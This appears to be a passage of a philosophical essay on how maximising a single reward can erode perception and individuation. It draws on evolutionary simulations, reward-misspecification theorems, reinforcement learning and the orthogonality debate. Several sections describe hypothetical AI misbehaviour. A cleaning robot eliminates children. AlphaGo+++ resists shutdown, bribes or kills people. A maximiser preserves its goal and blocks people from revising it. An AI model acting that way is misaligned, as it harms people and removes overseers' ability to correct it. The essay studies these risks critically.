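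The scrambling happens when more is not always better. Hoffman and colleagues give the example of water, since an animal can die of thirst or drown. Suppose the amount of water in a place varies from 0 to 100 units, the best amount is about 50, and the animal can see only four colours. An eye tuned to the truth could use one colour for each quarter of the range, in order, so an animal that saw the third colour would know there were between 50 and 75 units. But the second and third colours would be equally good signs, and each would cover amounts from nearly ideal to rather poor.

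An animal with eyes tuned to payoffs would see amounts close to the ideal of 50 units in one colour, amounts a little further away on either side in another, and so on. Because 20 and 80 units are equally far from the ideal, they would look the same. The animal could no longer tell too little from too much, but it would be much better at finding the right amount.

Hoffman and colleagues also describe a simulation in which this kind of vision evolved. Robots collected drink cans from squares that held between 0 and 10 cans each. A square with 5 cans was worth the most, 10 points, and the value fell on either side, reaching zero at 0 and 10 cans. Each robot saw every square as red or green, and its simulated genes determined which colour it saw for each number of cans. There were 2,048 possible ways of seeing. Each robot in the first generation had one chosen at random, and robots that scored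 well had more offspring.

After 500 generations, the successful robots all saw squares with 0, 1, 9 or 10 cans in one colour and squares with 2 to 8 cans in the other. Squares of the second colour were worth 6.6 points on average, and the rest were worth 0.5. A robot that saw 0 to 5 cans as red and 6 to 10 as green would have known more about the number of cans, but its two colours would have been worth 4.8 and 3.8 points, so they would have been little help in choosing where to go.

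Hoffman and colleagues conclude from results like these that natural selection favours accurate perception only when the payoff rises or falls steadily with the thing perceived. They compare human perception to a computer desktop. A blue icon helps you move or delete a file, but nothing inside the computer is blue. They think physical objects, and even space and time, are icons of this kind. They say we should take a snake seriously and leave it alone, without taking it literally. *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception* (2021) presents a theorem that, if perception works by making inferences about the world, a strategy that aims only at the highest expected payoff does better than one that first estimates the true state of the world.

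It takes a large inference to get from red and green squares to the claim that snakes are unreal. In the Psychonomic Society's *#interfacetheory*, a commentary on Hoffman's thesis, a critic points out that our inability to see X-rays limits our vision without making it false. But the second step of the argument about individuation needs only the weaker claim that selection for payoff removes distinctions that make no difference to payoff, and the simulations do show this.

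### When the goals keep changing

The robots had one fixed goal, but most animals have several, and people can acquire a new one in an afternoon. Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022) argue in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations* that this changes the result. A frog's eggs, for example, might need moderately salty water while its favourite food lives in fresh water. If the frog's perception is tuned to egg-laying, very fresh and very salty pools look the same to it, and it will find no food at half the pools that look fresh to it.

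The animal that needs water has the same problem. On an ordinary day it loses nothing by confusing 20 units with 80, because both are equally far from the ideal amount. But in a drought it needs as much water as it can get. If its eye is tuned to the old payoff, it can't tell 20 from 80, so it will choose at random and average 50 units, while an animal that can tell them apart will get 80.

Berke and colleagues tested the idea with simulations very like those of Hoffman's group, except that the payoff for each quantity of a resource could vary from one choice to the next. Agents saw each of 11 quantities as one of two colours. Each generation had 1,000 agents, which made 100 choices each and left offspring in proportion to their total payoff, with occasional mutations. An agent always knew the current payoffs and could change what it did, but it couldn't change what it saw. They counted a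 way of seeing as accurate if all the quantities of one colour were smaller than all the quantities of the other. Only about 1% of the possible ways of seeing met this criterion.

They ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each number of payoff functions. With a single payoff function, an accurate way of seeing became the most common in only 8% of the simulations, mostly by luck, when the best quantities were bunched at one end of the scale. The figure rose to 12% with five payoff functions, more than half with 200, and 97% with 2,000.

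Many of the randomly chosen payoff functions behind those numbers were nearly the same, so the numbers don't show that accuracy needs hundreds of goals. In another set of simulations, Berke and colleagues used just two payoff functions and varied how much they overlapped. Accurate perception won about 10% of the time when the two were almost identical, 91% of the time when they overlapped by half, and every time when they overlapped by only a tenth.

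All of this depends on the agent having to see the world the same way whatever it wants. If an apple looked one way to a hungry person and another way to someone who needed a missile, each appearance could be tuned to its own goal and neither would have to be accurate. Berke and colleagues think that human vision doesn't change with our goals in this way. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length still look unequal after we measure them. Some studies had reported that hills look steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks, but the effect disappeared when experimenters gave people another explanation for the backpack, so the participants had probably guessed what they were expected to say. Other psychologists still believe that goals affect what we see, and Berke and colleagues present their conclusion as conditional on the assumption that they don't. They also allow that Hoffman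 may be right about an animal with very few goals, such as a dung beetle.

Their simulations defend accurate perception, but the results are consistent with the second step of the argument. The agents distinguished low quantities from high ones because some of their payoffs depended on the distinction, and they usually lost it when the payoffs didn't. Their accuracy was also modest. With 2,000 payoff functions, the typical agent saw roughly the lower half of the scale in one colour and the upper half in the other, so it could not tell 7 units from 11.

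Berke and colleagues do undermine the assumption that an agent with one final goal will have narrow perception. The only final goal of Bostrom's machine is to count sand, but to do that it may have to find fuel, repair its sensors, avoid the tide and negotiate with the islanders. Each task has its own payoffs, and if the machine uses a single perceptual system for all of them, it will be under the same pressure towards accuracy as the frog. A capable maximiser in a complicated world could easily see more than a person does. The case for narrow perception is stronger where the tasks are all alike, as they may be for some learning systems trained on one measure.

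More perceptual capacity doesn't always make perception more accurate, though. Berke and colleagues expect that a system with more perceptual dimensions than tasks could dedicate some dimensions to each task. Each dimension could then be tuned to the payoff of its task, and none would have to reflect the world accurately. By that reasoning, Hoffman's theory would be more likely to apply to a machine with rich senses and few tasks than to a frog.

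These simulations also did not require agents to find where one thing stops and the next begins. Smith warned against "inscription errors", in which theorists build their own way of dividing up the world into a model and then believe they have discovered it. In both sets of simulations, the programmers had already separated the resources into units, and the agents only had to colour them. The results show which differences in quantity an agent will preserve under pressure, but not how it would individuate objects.

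### Caring which one it is

A father is giving lunch to his identical twin daughters, who are sitting side by side. They like the same food, and each gets a bowl of it. Nothing about the lunch depends on which girl is which, but if he realised he had lost track, he would still be troubled, and he would look for the small scar that tells them apart.

This case is harder for a maximiser than the water. A maximiser whose goals change has reason to track differences between things, such as how much water there is or how ripe an apple is, because sooner or later some goal will depend on them. It has much less reason to keep track of which is which when two things are alike. A perfect copy of the grandmother's cup would be just as good as the original for drinking, throwing or holding pencils. Like the crosses in Pylyshyn and Storm's experiment, the two cups differ only in their history, and 2,000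 goals that ignore history would give no more reason to track it than one such goal would.

History often matters in practice. If one twin has had an injection and the other hasn't, the doctor needs to know which is which, and a shopkeeper needs to remember which customer has paid. A maximiser with tasks like these would keep track of individuals for as long as the tasks required. It would have no reason to keep track of the twins over lunch, except as a precaution.

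The same explanation doesn't fully account for the father. He will need to know tomorrow who has a fever, so he is in the habit of knowing today, but he would want to know even without that need. If a nurse promised to take care of every fever and injection from now on, he would hardly stop minding which daughter he was talking to. The mathematician Olle Häggström, who has challenged critics to name any kind of cognition that serves no goal, could also say that the father already has a goal, which is to care for each of his daughters. That is true, but knowing which girl is which is more than a means to that goal. He can't love each of them as the person she is while treating them as interchangeable, so telling them apart is part of loving them.

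The evidence from infants supports such an interest less strongly than it may appear to. The 10-month-olds looked longer at a stage with a toy missing, although nobody rewarded them for it and they had no use for the toy. This shows that they expected two objects, but not that they cared about objects as such, since infants look longer at many surprising things, and doing so is a good way to learn. The adults at least gave something up to get useless answers to trivia questions. Nobody seems to have run a similar experiment on individuation, in which people could give something up to find out which of two identical things was which, even though knowing would be of no use to them.

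Imagine that a stroke leaves the birdwatcher unable to see separate things. She sees patches of colour that run into each other, but a device on her wrist guides her hand to whatever she needs and steers her round the furniture. She gets her meals, keeps her appointments and never falls over. Most people would say that she had lost something important. Some of the loss comes from her other ends, since she can no longer watch birds or see her friend's face. It is harder to say how much a twin sister who had never cared for birds or company would lose if she had the same stroke and the same device. She would plausibly lose something too, but anyone who thinks that well-being consists in satisfied desires will want to know which of her desires the stroke has frustrated.

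But nobody cares about every distinction. We walk along a beach without wondering whether we have seen this pebble before, and Pylyshyn's observers could follow several targets without remembering which was which. The first step of the argument is more believable if it means that people have an interest in living among separate, lasting things and being able to attend to any of them, and a much stronger interest in certain individuals. It would be false if it meant that people have an interest in every object they could pick out. An agent could ignore millions of distinctions between pebbles without harming these interests, but confusing the twins would harm them at once.

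A utility function could include the father's wish to know which twin is which, just as it could include curiosity, so the loss occurs only if whoever writes the function leaves the wish out. They might leave it out because people usually list what they lack or fear losing, and hardly anyone has lacked the ability to see the world as made up of separate things.

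## How maximising one measure displaces other interests

An agent with spare memory could keep distinctions that it never uses to pursue its goal. Maximising that goal displaces them only if the agent's memory is limited and it can use all of that memory to pursue the goal.

### Dividing ten units of capacity

Suppose a robot that tidies a house has 10 units of memory for what it sees. It can use x units for tidying and y for telling apart things that look alike, such as a grandmother's cup and a copy of it. The first unit used for either purpose helps more than the tenth, so we can represent the benefits as √x and √y.

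If the robot maximises √x alone, it gives all 10 units of memory to tidying, and y is 0. But telling things apart may help a little with tidying, since the family complains less when each cup goes back to its owner's shelf. Suppose the robot therefore maximises √x + 0.2√y. At the best split, a little more memory would help equally in either use. This happens when y = 0.2²x = 0.04x. Since x and y add up to 10, y is about 0.4.

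The family cares more than this about telling its cups apart. If its concern is √x + 0.5√y, where x is the number of units given to tidying and y the number given to telling things apart, the best y is 0.5²x, or a quarter of x. Out of 10 units, 8 then go to tidying and 2 to telling things apart.

| What the robot maximises | x | y | Score by the family's concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| √x | 10 | 0 | 3.16 |
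| √x + 0.2√y | 9.6 | 0.4 | 3.41 |
| √x + 0.5√y | 8 | 2 | 3.54 |

The robot in the second row has a fifth as much memory for distinctions as the family would choose, but it avoids about two thirds of the loss in the first row. If most distinctions help a task at least slightly, a maximiser will usually leave people with too little of something, and only occasionally with none.

More memory does not help if the robot maximises √x alone, because it would use all 100 units for tidying, just as it would use all 10. More memory does help if distinctions have some use. With 100 units, the second robot would spend almost 4 on telling things apart, nearly twice the 2 units the family wanted when the robot had 10. Whether this is enough depends on the family's interest. If the family only wants the robot to recognise a few treasured objects, 2 units may be enough however large the memory is. But if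 its interests are still described by √x + 0.5√y, it would now want the robot to spend 20 units on telling things apart.

Some tasks also can use only a limited amount of memory. A program that already plays noughts and crosses perfectly gains nothing from more memory, so there is no reason to take any from other uses. Displacement requires a goal for which more is always better, or at least one that is far from satisfied.

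### When the goal leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, asked in general when it is harmful to optimise a goal that omits some of what a person values. They assumed a person who can change the world only through a robot, and made the following further assumptions:

- The world has L attributes, and the person is better off with more of any of them.
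- The robot's goal mentions only J of the attributes, where J is less than L, and its score rises with each one it mentions.
- The attributes compete. Having more of any one leaves less room for the others.
- Each attribute has a lowest possible level.
- The robot changes the world gradually and goes on until its score is as high as possible, or rises without limit.

Their first theorem is that if the world settles down, every attribute the goal omits ends up at its lowest level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could raise its score by reducing that attribute a little and using the freed resources to increase something the goal mentions, so the world would not yet have settled down. For example, the tidying robot that maximises √x leaves y at its minimum of 0.

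That may not be a disaster, because an attribute's lowest level might be tolerable. The second theorem therefore gives the conditions under which the person ends up arbitrarily badly off. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to cause this harm. The result holds regardless of the robot's skill or which attributes are mentioned, as long as some are omitted.

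The first condition usually holds when people care less about each further unit of something, or when each further unit requires giving up more of something else. It fails when attributes trade at a constant rate. For example, if a company could always gain one unit of revenue by giving up one unit of well-being, and people valued the two equally, the exchange could continue forever without making anyone worse off.

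Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the problem with a system that recommends posts to users. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. The total value is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being extremely hard, so the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue and quality. Suppose it begins with a feed that is high in diversity and well-being:

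| | Revenue | Quality | Diversity | Well-being | What the system maximises | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| At the end | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The system's own score rises throughout. The total also rises at first, so anyone who checked the results early would think the measure was good.

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) compares designers specifying a machine's reward to people drawing up a contract, who routinely leave things out because a complete contract would be impossible or too expensive to write. It recommends that researchers assume a gap between the reward and what people value, and design the machine to allow for it.

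Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe two ways to protect interests that a robot's goal omits. One is to forbid the robot to change anything the goal omits, so that any gain in its score is also a gain for the person. This is hard when nobody has a list of what the goal omits. The other is to keep revising the goal. At each step, the person names the attributes she currently cares most about and lets the robot improve them for a short time. This works only if she notices what she is losing, and if the robot does not waste resources, change the world faster than she can react, or prevent her from changing its goal.

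Memory for distinctions fits the model only partly. It can't fall below zero, so the worst result in the robot example is a score of 3.16 instead of 3.54. More importantly, the theorems assume that reducing an omitted attribute always makes room for more of the others. If the robot needs to tell cups apart to tidy them, reducing that ability would make tidying harder. So the theorems apply to perception only where dropping distinctions frees capacity for the task. How often that happens is an empirical question about real tasks and learning systems.

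### How learning systems merge situations

In reinforcement learning, a system tries out actions and adjusts its behaviour to increase its reward. Researchers usually describe its task as a Markov decision process (MDP), which lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the rewards, and the probability that an action leads from one situation to another. The number of situations can be enormous, so researchers let the system treat many of them as one, which they call state abstraction.

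The strictest common version is bisimulation. Under the definition in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion* (2026), two situations can be merged only if every action earns the same immediate reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to the same groups of merged situations. Two empty corridors that both earn nothing can't be merged if only one of them leads to the charging point. *Learning Causal State Representations of Partially Observable Environments* (2019) gives the example of a system that tracks where the dishes are in a room and how dirty they are, but ignores the wallpaper.

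A robot rewarded for serving lunch to identical twins could treat the situations before and after the girls swap seats as the same. If it will later be rewarded for giving one of them her medicine, it must distinguish the two situations.

Walsh, Li and Littman compare five kinds of state abstraction in *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, with looser kinds merging more situations. The loosest merges all situations in which the same action is best, even if that action is worth much more in some than in others. This loses nothing if the system already has the best action for each situation, but a plan worked out from the merged situations may be wrong.

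Walsh and colleagues show this in a small grid world with four features: a horizontal position, a vertical position, a colour and a counter. They recorded which features each method kept in one version, then had a system plan with only those features in versions where the colour and counter could take different numbers of values. A method that preserved the value of every action kept the colour and both positions, while one that preserved only the best action and its value kept just the two positions. Both still led to the best plan. The method that discarded the most kept only the horizontal position, and standard planning then produced a worse plan. So a system that discards as much as its current behaviour allows can perform worse in a new setting, even by its own measure.

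A system can also merge situations because it never goes where the difference between them would matter. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a long chain of positions with a reward near one end. The method it studies gives more weight to the places the system visits often. If the system always moves away from the reward, it observes only a reward of zero and the method merges the positions, which does not happen if the system always moves towards the reward.

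Some researchers recommend dropping distinctions that an agent doesn't need for planning. In *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020), Grimm, Barreto and colleagues argue that an agent with limited capacity, planning with an internal model of its surroundings, should not try to predict everything. The model only has to give the right answers when the agent works out how good its situations and plans are. *Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) reports that models learned this way can outperform models of equal capacity learned in the usual way, which may use capacity on irrelevant things. Grimm and colleagues think the same principle explains the success of MuZero, a DeepMind program that plays Go, chess and video games.

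Their mathematics also shows that a model has less room for error as the agent has more to do. In a world with 10 situations and 2 actions in each, a model of which situation follows which has 180 numbers to fill in. If the model must give the right answers for two suitably different policies and five suitably different ways of valuing situations, at most 100 of those numbers remain free. With ten ways of valuing situations, none remain free, and only the true model passes. This agrees with the simulations of evolved perception in which agents with varied goals kept distinctions that agents with a single goal lost. It also supports the premise that a maximiser keeps a distinction only as far as it serves the maximiser's goals, since a model that passes the test can be wrong about anything the test does not cover.

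### Whether reward narrows language models' answers

Language models provide a different kind of evidence because researchers can compare a model before and after training. Many recent models go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer to a mathematical or coding problem is right. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes several answers to each problem, and training makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

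*UpSkill* (2026) explains with a small example why this could reduce variety. Suppose the right answer to a type of question is yes 70% of the time and no 30% of the time, and the model can't tell which cases are which. Training to predict the answers would teach it to say yes 70% of the time. Training for reward would teach it always to say yes, which is the best policy for a single attempt:

One attempt, matching the odds: (0.7 × 0.7) + (0.3 × 0.3) = 0.58

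One attempt, always yes: 0.70

But suppose the model has two independent attempts and only one has to be right. A model that matches the odds fails only if it gives the wrong answer twice:

Two attempts, matching the odds: (0.7 × 0.91) + (0.3 × 0.51) = 0.79

Two attempts, always yes: 0.70

The model that is better at one attempt is worse at two, because its second answer never adds anything.

Measurements on real models show a similar loss of variety. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) compares versions of Alibaba's open model Qwen-2.5 on six sets of mathematical problems. It uses three measures to score the diversity of the correct solutions among eight attempts at each problem. After GRPO training, all three scores were lower on all six sets. On grade-school problems, one score fell from 0.59 to 0.38 and another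 from 0.45 to 0.29. On Olympiad problems, the same two scores fell less, from 0.48 to 0.44 and from 0.55 to 0.47. Because the scores cover only correct solutions, a checker that looks only at the final answer would not register the loss, but a student who wanted to see a second way of solving the problem would.

In 2025, researchers disagreed about whether such training also reduces what a model can do. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models did better when both had many attempts. They concluded that training mostly made the model more likely to use solutions it could already find. Liu and colleagues answered in *ProRL* that longer training on a wider mix of tasks let a model solve problems that the original failed however often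 it tried. Both results can hold if whether training narrows a model's abilities depends on how long it lasts, how varied the tasks are, and what the trainers do to keep the model's answers varied.

Explanations of the cause also differ. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) treats diversity collapse as a problem of training for too long. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), which covers models trained on human preferences, attributes it partly to raters' tendency to prefer familiar text. If so, the reward itself favours typical answers, and even a model that maximised it perfectly would produce them.

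The guide also describes a way to recover some of the variety without new training. A model asked for a joke about coffee tends to give its most typical one. If the user instead asks for five jokes and the probability of each, it gives less likely and more original ones. The model must therefore still contain at least some of what the training removed from its usual answers. This qualifies the displacement claim, because an agent may be able to recover a distinction it has stopped using, though not one it never stored.

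Trainers can also reward variety directly. Rewarding answers for their closeness to a reference answer often makes a model's output much less varied very quickly. *DARL* (2026) addresses this by also rewarding answers that differ moderately from the reference. But variety is no easier to capture in one number than other things people value. In the comparison of Qwen models, a method called R1-Zero-Div raised one diversity score to 1.00 on a set of competition problems, while another fell to 0.25, compared with 0.57 for the untrained model and 0.47 for the model with ordinary GRPO training.

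These experiments show that training high-capacity systems on one measure can reduce something the measure ignores, and that the size of the reduction varies with the task and the method. None of them tested whether a system could tell objects apart.

### Perception as a by-product of reward

An agent may need much more perception and knowledge than its goal would suggest. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) builds a general theory on this idea, proposing that intelligence and all its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. A designer can produce a particular ability by rewarding it directly, for example by rewarding a system each time it identifies an object. The paper hypothesises that the abilities will appear without such specific rewards, because a complicated environment makes them necessary for obtaining almost any reward.

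The main example in "Reward is enough" is a kitchen robot rewarded only for cleanliness. To keep the kitchen clean, it must tell clean utensils from dirty ones, even in clutter or glare, and remember where they are. Following conversations would help it predict messes, and knowing how to persuade children to be tidier would help it prevent them. Even a reward of +1 for each round pebble could require an agent to understand tides, recruit helpers, invent tools and build a company.

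Existing systems offer some support. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program rewarded only for winning, discovered new opening sequences in Go and learned to play safe when it was ahead. Silver and colleagues also mention robot arms that were rewarded for successful grips and learned to separate one object from the others around it and to follow a moving object. Those abilities are close to individuation, and nobody had rewarded them separately.

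This is good evidence against the idea that a simple goal must produce crude perception. But Silver and colleagues also accept much of the argument for displacement. They say that a rich environment contains far more to know than an agent with limited capacity could store, so an agent in the Arctic should learn about ice and polar bears, and one in Africa about savannah and lions. They expect a learning agent to develop the abilities that are "repeatedly demanded by its environment", which leaves out any distinction it never needs to gain reward. The pebble collector must recognise round pebbles and should recognise each of its business partners, but it has no use for remembering which pebble it found first. Most people would not care about that either, so its perception might suit them well, but it might not if they asked it to look after a particular pebble, such as a gift from someone's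 grandmother.

TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, a 2021 commentary, calls the hypothesis that reward is enough so vague as to be almost meaningless. It objects that Silver and colleagues keep asserting the hypothesis because observed abilities are consistent with it, without offering specific evidence. The objection has some merit, because we can explain any ability an animal has or lacks by saying that its environment did or did not require it. The examples of AlphaZero and the robot arms are more specific, though Silver and colleagues admit that the environments in these examples are far narrower than those animals face.

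In *Reward is not enough*, Glukhov (2022) objects to the kitchen robot example. He argues that maximising cleanliness would not necessarily produce the helpful abilities, because the robot could instead destroy every source of mess, including the utensils, the pets, the children and their parents. To prevent this, its designers must impose rules about what it may not do. They could build these rules into the reward, but an intelligent human would still have to supply them and revise them when a parakeet or a toddler joins the household. The robot also cannot learn by trial and error that it must not kill.

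Silver and colleagues suggested that a person might judge the kitchen's cleanliness by inspecting it occasionally. An inspector would presumably give a low score if the children were missing, but that score would reflect interests that the word "cleanliness" doesn't cover, and it would come too late. Glukhov's objection is mainly about what the robot does, not what it can perceive. To set about removing the children, a robot would have to distinguish them from the furniture very reliably. An agent can therefore make every distinction people care about and still destroy the things they wanted to distinguish.

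Glukhov's second objection is about perception. Every sense takes substantial resources to maintain, and senses compete for them. Web-building spiders have poor eyesight but are very sensitive to touch and vibration. Some species have lost senses as they evolved, apparently to improve others. Glukhov thinks such trade-offs refute the reward hypothesis, because the benefits and resource demands of different senses have no common unit, and weighing them requires specifying a separate problem for each environment. A defender could answer that the number of surviving offspring supplies the common unit, and that maximising this single measure would produce exactly these trade-offs. If so, spiders have poor eyesight because better eyesight would not have increased their number of surviving offspring, which makes them better evidence for displacement than against the reward hypothesis.

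In *Scalar reward is not enough*, Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) accept that maximising reward could produce intelligence, but deny that the reward should always be a single number. They concede that one number may be enough for learning, knowledge and imitation. They think perception is harder because an agent must balance the harm from a mistake against the effort of looking again, and the right balance may change over time.

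Part of their case is mathematical. Suppose a designer can build one of three robots and scores each out of 10 for tidying and for telling objects apart. The scores, in that order, are (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). If the designer gives each score a fixed weight, with the weights summing to 1, and adds the results, at least one of the extreme robots gets 5 or more, while the balanced robot gets 4. The balanced robot never gets the highest total, whatever the weights, though a family that wanted a reasonable amount of both would choose it. A different formula could rank it first, such as one that counts only the lower of the two scores. The problem is therefore the fixed weights rather than the use of a single number, except where one aim takes absolute priority over another.

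They also argue that an agent that observes only its total reward has no basis for adapting when the reward changes, whereas one that receives several rewards separately can learn about all of them, including those that don't affect its present choices. A robot with separate rewards could learn which cup is which while its only task was tidying, and use that knowledge as soon as somebody asked. It would still need the memory, and someone would have to include the cups among its rewards.

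### When people adopt the measure

A machine's designers may forget to give it an interest, whereas people start out with many interests and can lose them. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes one way this happens in *Value Capture* (2024). A person with rich and subtle values enters a setting that offers simpler, usually numerical versions of them, which come to dominate her reasoning. His examples include step counts on fitness trackers, likes on social media and citation rates in research.

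The birdwatcher who gave up difficult warblers to climb a website's ranking may be a case of value capture. The ranking has captured her values if she no longer notices that she used to enjoy the warblers, but not if she tries to win for one weekend and then goes back to her willow. Nguyen has written at length about games, in which people take up a simple goal and drop it when the game is over.

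He thinks institutional measures are simple because a university or a company needs numbers that mean the same thing in every department, and so leaves out whatever only someone close to the work could judge. A citation count can be used anywhere because it doesn't measure whether a paper was beautiful or whether it helped a particular student understand a proof. People who let such a number decide what they care about are accepting values that someone else designed for another purpose.

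Numbers can help people too. A man who vaguely wants to be healthier may never go for a walk until his watch starts counting his steps. If he comes to enjoy the walks, the count has given him a new interest. Nguyen is concerned about people who stop asking whether the measure still serves them. The man could ask this when he is ill and pacing round his bedroom to reach 10,000 steps.

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that paying people for the part of a job that is easy to measure can draw their effort away from the rest, and *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) connects their work to the design of rewards for machines. A teacher paid by test results, for example, may spend less time encouraging curiosity but still value it as much as before, whereas in value capture the teacher would stop valuing it.

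*Undermining Children's Intrinsic Interest with Extrinsic Reward* (1973), by Mark Lepper, David Greene and Richard Nisbett, reports a field experiment on whether rewarding children for an activity they enjoy can make them less interested in it. The researchers chose 51 nursery-school children who already liked drawing with felt-tip pens in their free time. They promised some of the children a certificate with a gold star and a ribbon for drawing, gave others the same certificate as a surprise afterwards, and gave the rest nothing. A week or two later, the teachers put the pens out again without offering an award. The children who had been promised the certificate spent about 9% of their free time drawing, compared with about 17% for those who had received nothing and about 18% for those who had been surprised.

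The children who received the same certificate as a surprise lost none of their interest in drawing, so the certificate reduced interest only when children had drawn in order to get it. Lepper and his colleagues thought that the children who drew for the certificate had come to see drawing as something one does for a prize.

Psychologists have argued ever since about how general the effect is. Judy Cameron and David Pierce reviewed the experiments in 1994 and concluded that it was limited and easy to avoid. Edward Deci, Richard Koestner and Richard Ryan disagreed after reviewing 128 experiments in 1999. They found that people who expected a tangible reward for an interesting task usually chose to do less of it afterwards, while praise tended to make adults do more. Rewards did not have the same effect on dull tasks, since people had little interest in them to lose.

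## Whether intelligence includes judging one's own ends

A birdwatcher who has spent a year climbing a website's ranking can ask whether the ranking is worth climbing. If asking that question well takes intelligence, a far more intelligent machine should be better at it. It would then seem odd for such a machine to go on counting grains of sand for ever.

### Müller and Cannon's argument

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, raise this problem for the usual argument that AI could wipe out humanity. They reconstruct that argument as follows:

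- Singularity claim: people could realistically build a superintelligent AI, and they would not be able to control it.
- Orthogonality thesis: an agent can combine any goals with any degree of intelligence.
- Conclusion: a superintelligent AI could drive humanity to extinction.

Müller and Cannon think both premises are true when read charitably, but "intelligence" then means something different in each. The singularity claim is about general intelligence, the whole range of human cognitive abilities at human level or above. It goes back to I. J. Good, who reasoned in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all such activities would design even better machines. The orthogonality thesis is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to reach given goals without reflecting on them. The argument is therefore invalid, in the same way as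 "feathers are light, nothing light is dark, so no feather is dark", which uses "light" in two senses.

The obvious repair is to use "intelligence" in one sense throughout. If it always means general intelligence, Müller and Cannon think the orthogonality thesis becomes implausible. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point of the game is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. People also reconsider much more important goals, and act on the result. A defender of the thesis would have to say that a superintelligent agent couldn't or wouldn't reflect on its goals, would never revise them, or would revise them without acting differently. Since people reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly, Müller and Cannon see no reason why a more capable agent would not.

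Müller and Cannon doubt that a machine would be dangerous enough to pose a threat if "intelligence" always means instrumental intelligence. AlphaGo plays Go better than any person, but it threatens nobody because its information is limited to the board. To become a threat, it would have to realise that it needs electricity, or that it could disable its opponents. They compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out an order, with a general, who must keep working out what the problem is and may give up a battle to win the war. They think a machine that could widen its view like the general would have more than instrumental intelligence.

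Müller and Cannon imagine "AlphaGo+++", a vastly improved Go player. According to those who warn of the risk, it could think that it can't win if someone turns it off, that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But it apparently could not think that winning by better play is more honourable than winning by bribery, that stabbing people hurts them, or that some things are more important than Go. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that can work out what is relevant to winning would stop before it saw the relevance of reflecting on its goals. The line between the thoughts it can and cannot have, they write, "seems to be arbitrary".

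The line between the permitted and forbidden thoughts is less arbitrary than it looks, because all the permitted ones are about ways to win at Go. The general who gives up a battle is also reasoning about means, since she still wants to win the war. Asking whether the war is worth winning is a different kind of reasoning, and someone who can do the first can't obviously do the second. But Müller and Cannon are right that it would be strange if the machine couldn't entertain the forbidden thoughts, since a machine that understood people well enough to bribe them would need to know a good deal about honour and pain.

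### Häggström's reply

Häggström's *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021) agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its goals, because that follows from the definition of superintelligence. He agrees that it would act on whatever goal it ended up with, since an AI's goal is simply what it acts towards. He isn't sure how often it would reflect on its final goal, and thinks this may depend on its design, but he expects this reflection would hardly ever change the goal.

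His reason is the one Bostrom gave for expecting machines to preserve their goals. Suppose a machine whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible evaluates whether to switch to preserving ecosystems. Because it still has its original goal, it compares the two goals by how many paperclips each would lead to, and it nearly always keeps the one it has.

Häggström describes an exception. A more powerful machine captures the paperclip maximiser and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. The captor threatens to smash the maximiser and destroy every paperclip in reach if it refuses, and promises to maintain a heap of 10^17 paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden, if it obeys. The maximiser calculates that obeying will leave more paperclips in existence, so it changes its goal.

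He answers the question about AlphaGo+++ by distinguishing two senses in which a thought can be accessible to a machine. The machine may be able to consider whether the thought is true, or it may also be able to conclude that it is. Greater intelligence makes it harder to conclude something false, such as that the moon is made of green cheese. AlphaGo+++ can certainly consider the statement that killing all humans has negative utility, other things being equal. If "negative utility" means fewer wins at Go, the statement is false and an intelligent machine will reject it. If it means less pleasure and more suffering in the world, the machine can accept the statement and carry on, because it isn't trying to reduce suffering.

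Häggström suggests that people who revise their goals are confused about what their final goals are, so they try out one after another until something suits them. On this view, they are not showing an ability that the machine lacks. His example of a human as single-minded as the machine is a drug addict who robs his poor old mother to pay for heroin. But many addicts wish they didn't want the drug. In wishing this, they are judging one of their own ends, and it isn't obvious that they would be thinking more clearly if they didn't.

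The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine couldn't discover that ecosystems matter more than paperclips by some deeper standard, and then switch goals. Häggström replied that its goal would then have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier, not simply to make paperclips. The problem is that this reply can accommodate any change of goal. If a lawyer gives up the law after thirty years to keep bees, we can always say that her goal was to practise law until something better came along, but we would only know this after she had changed careers.

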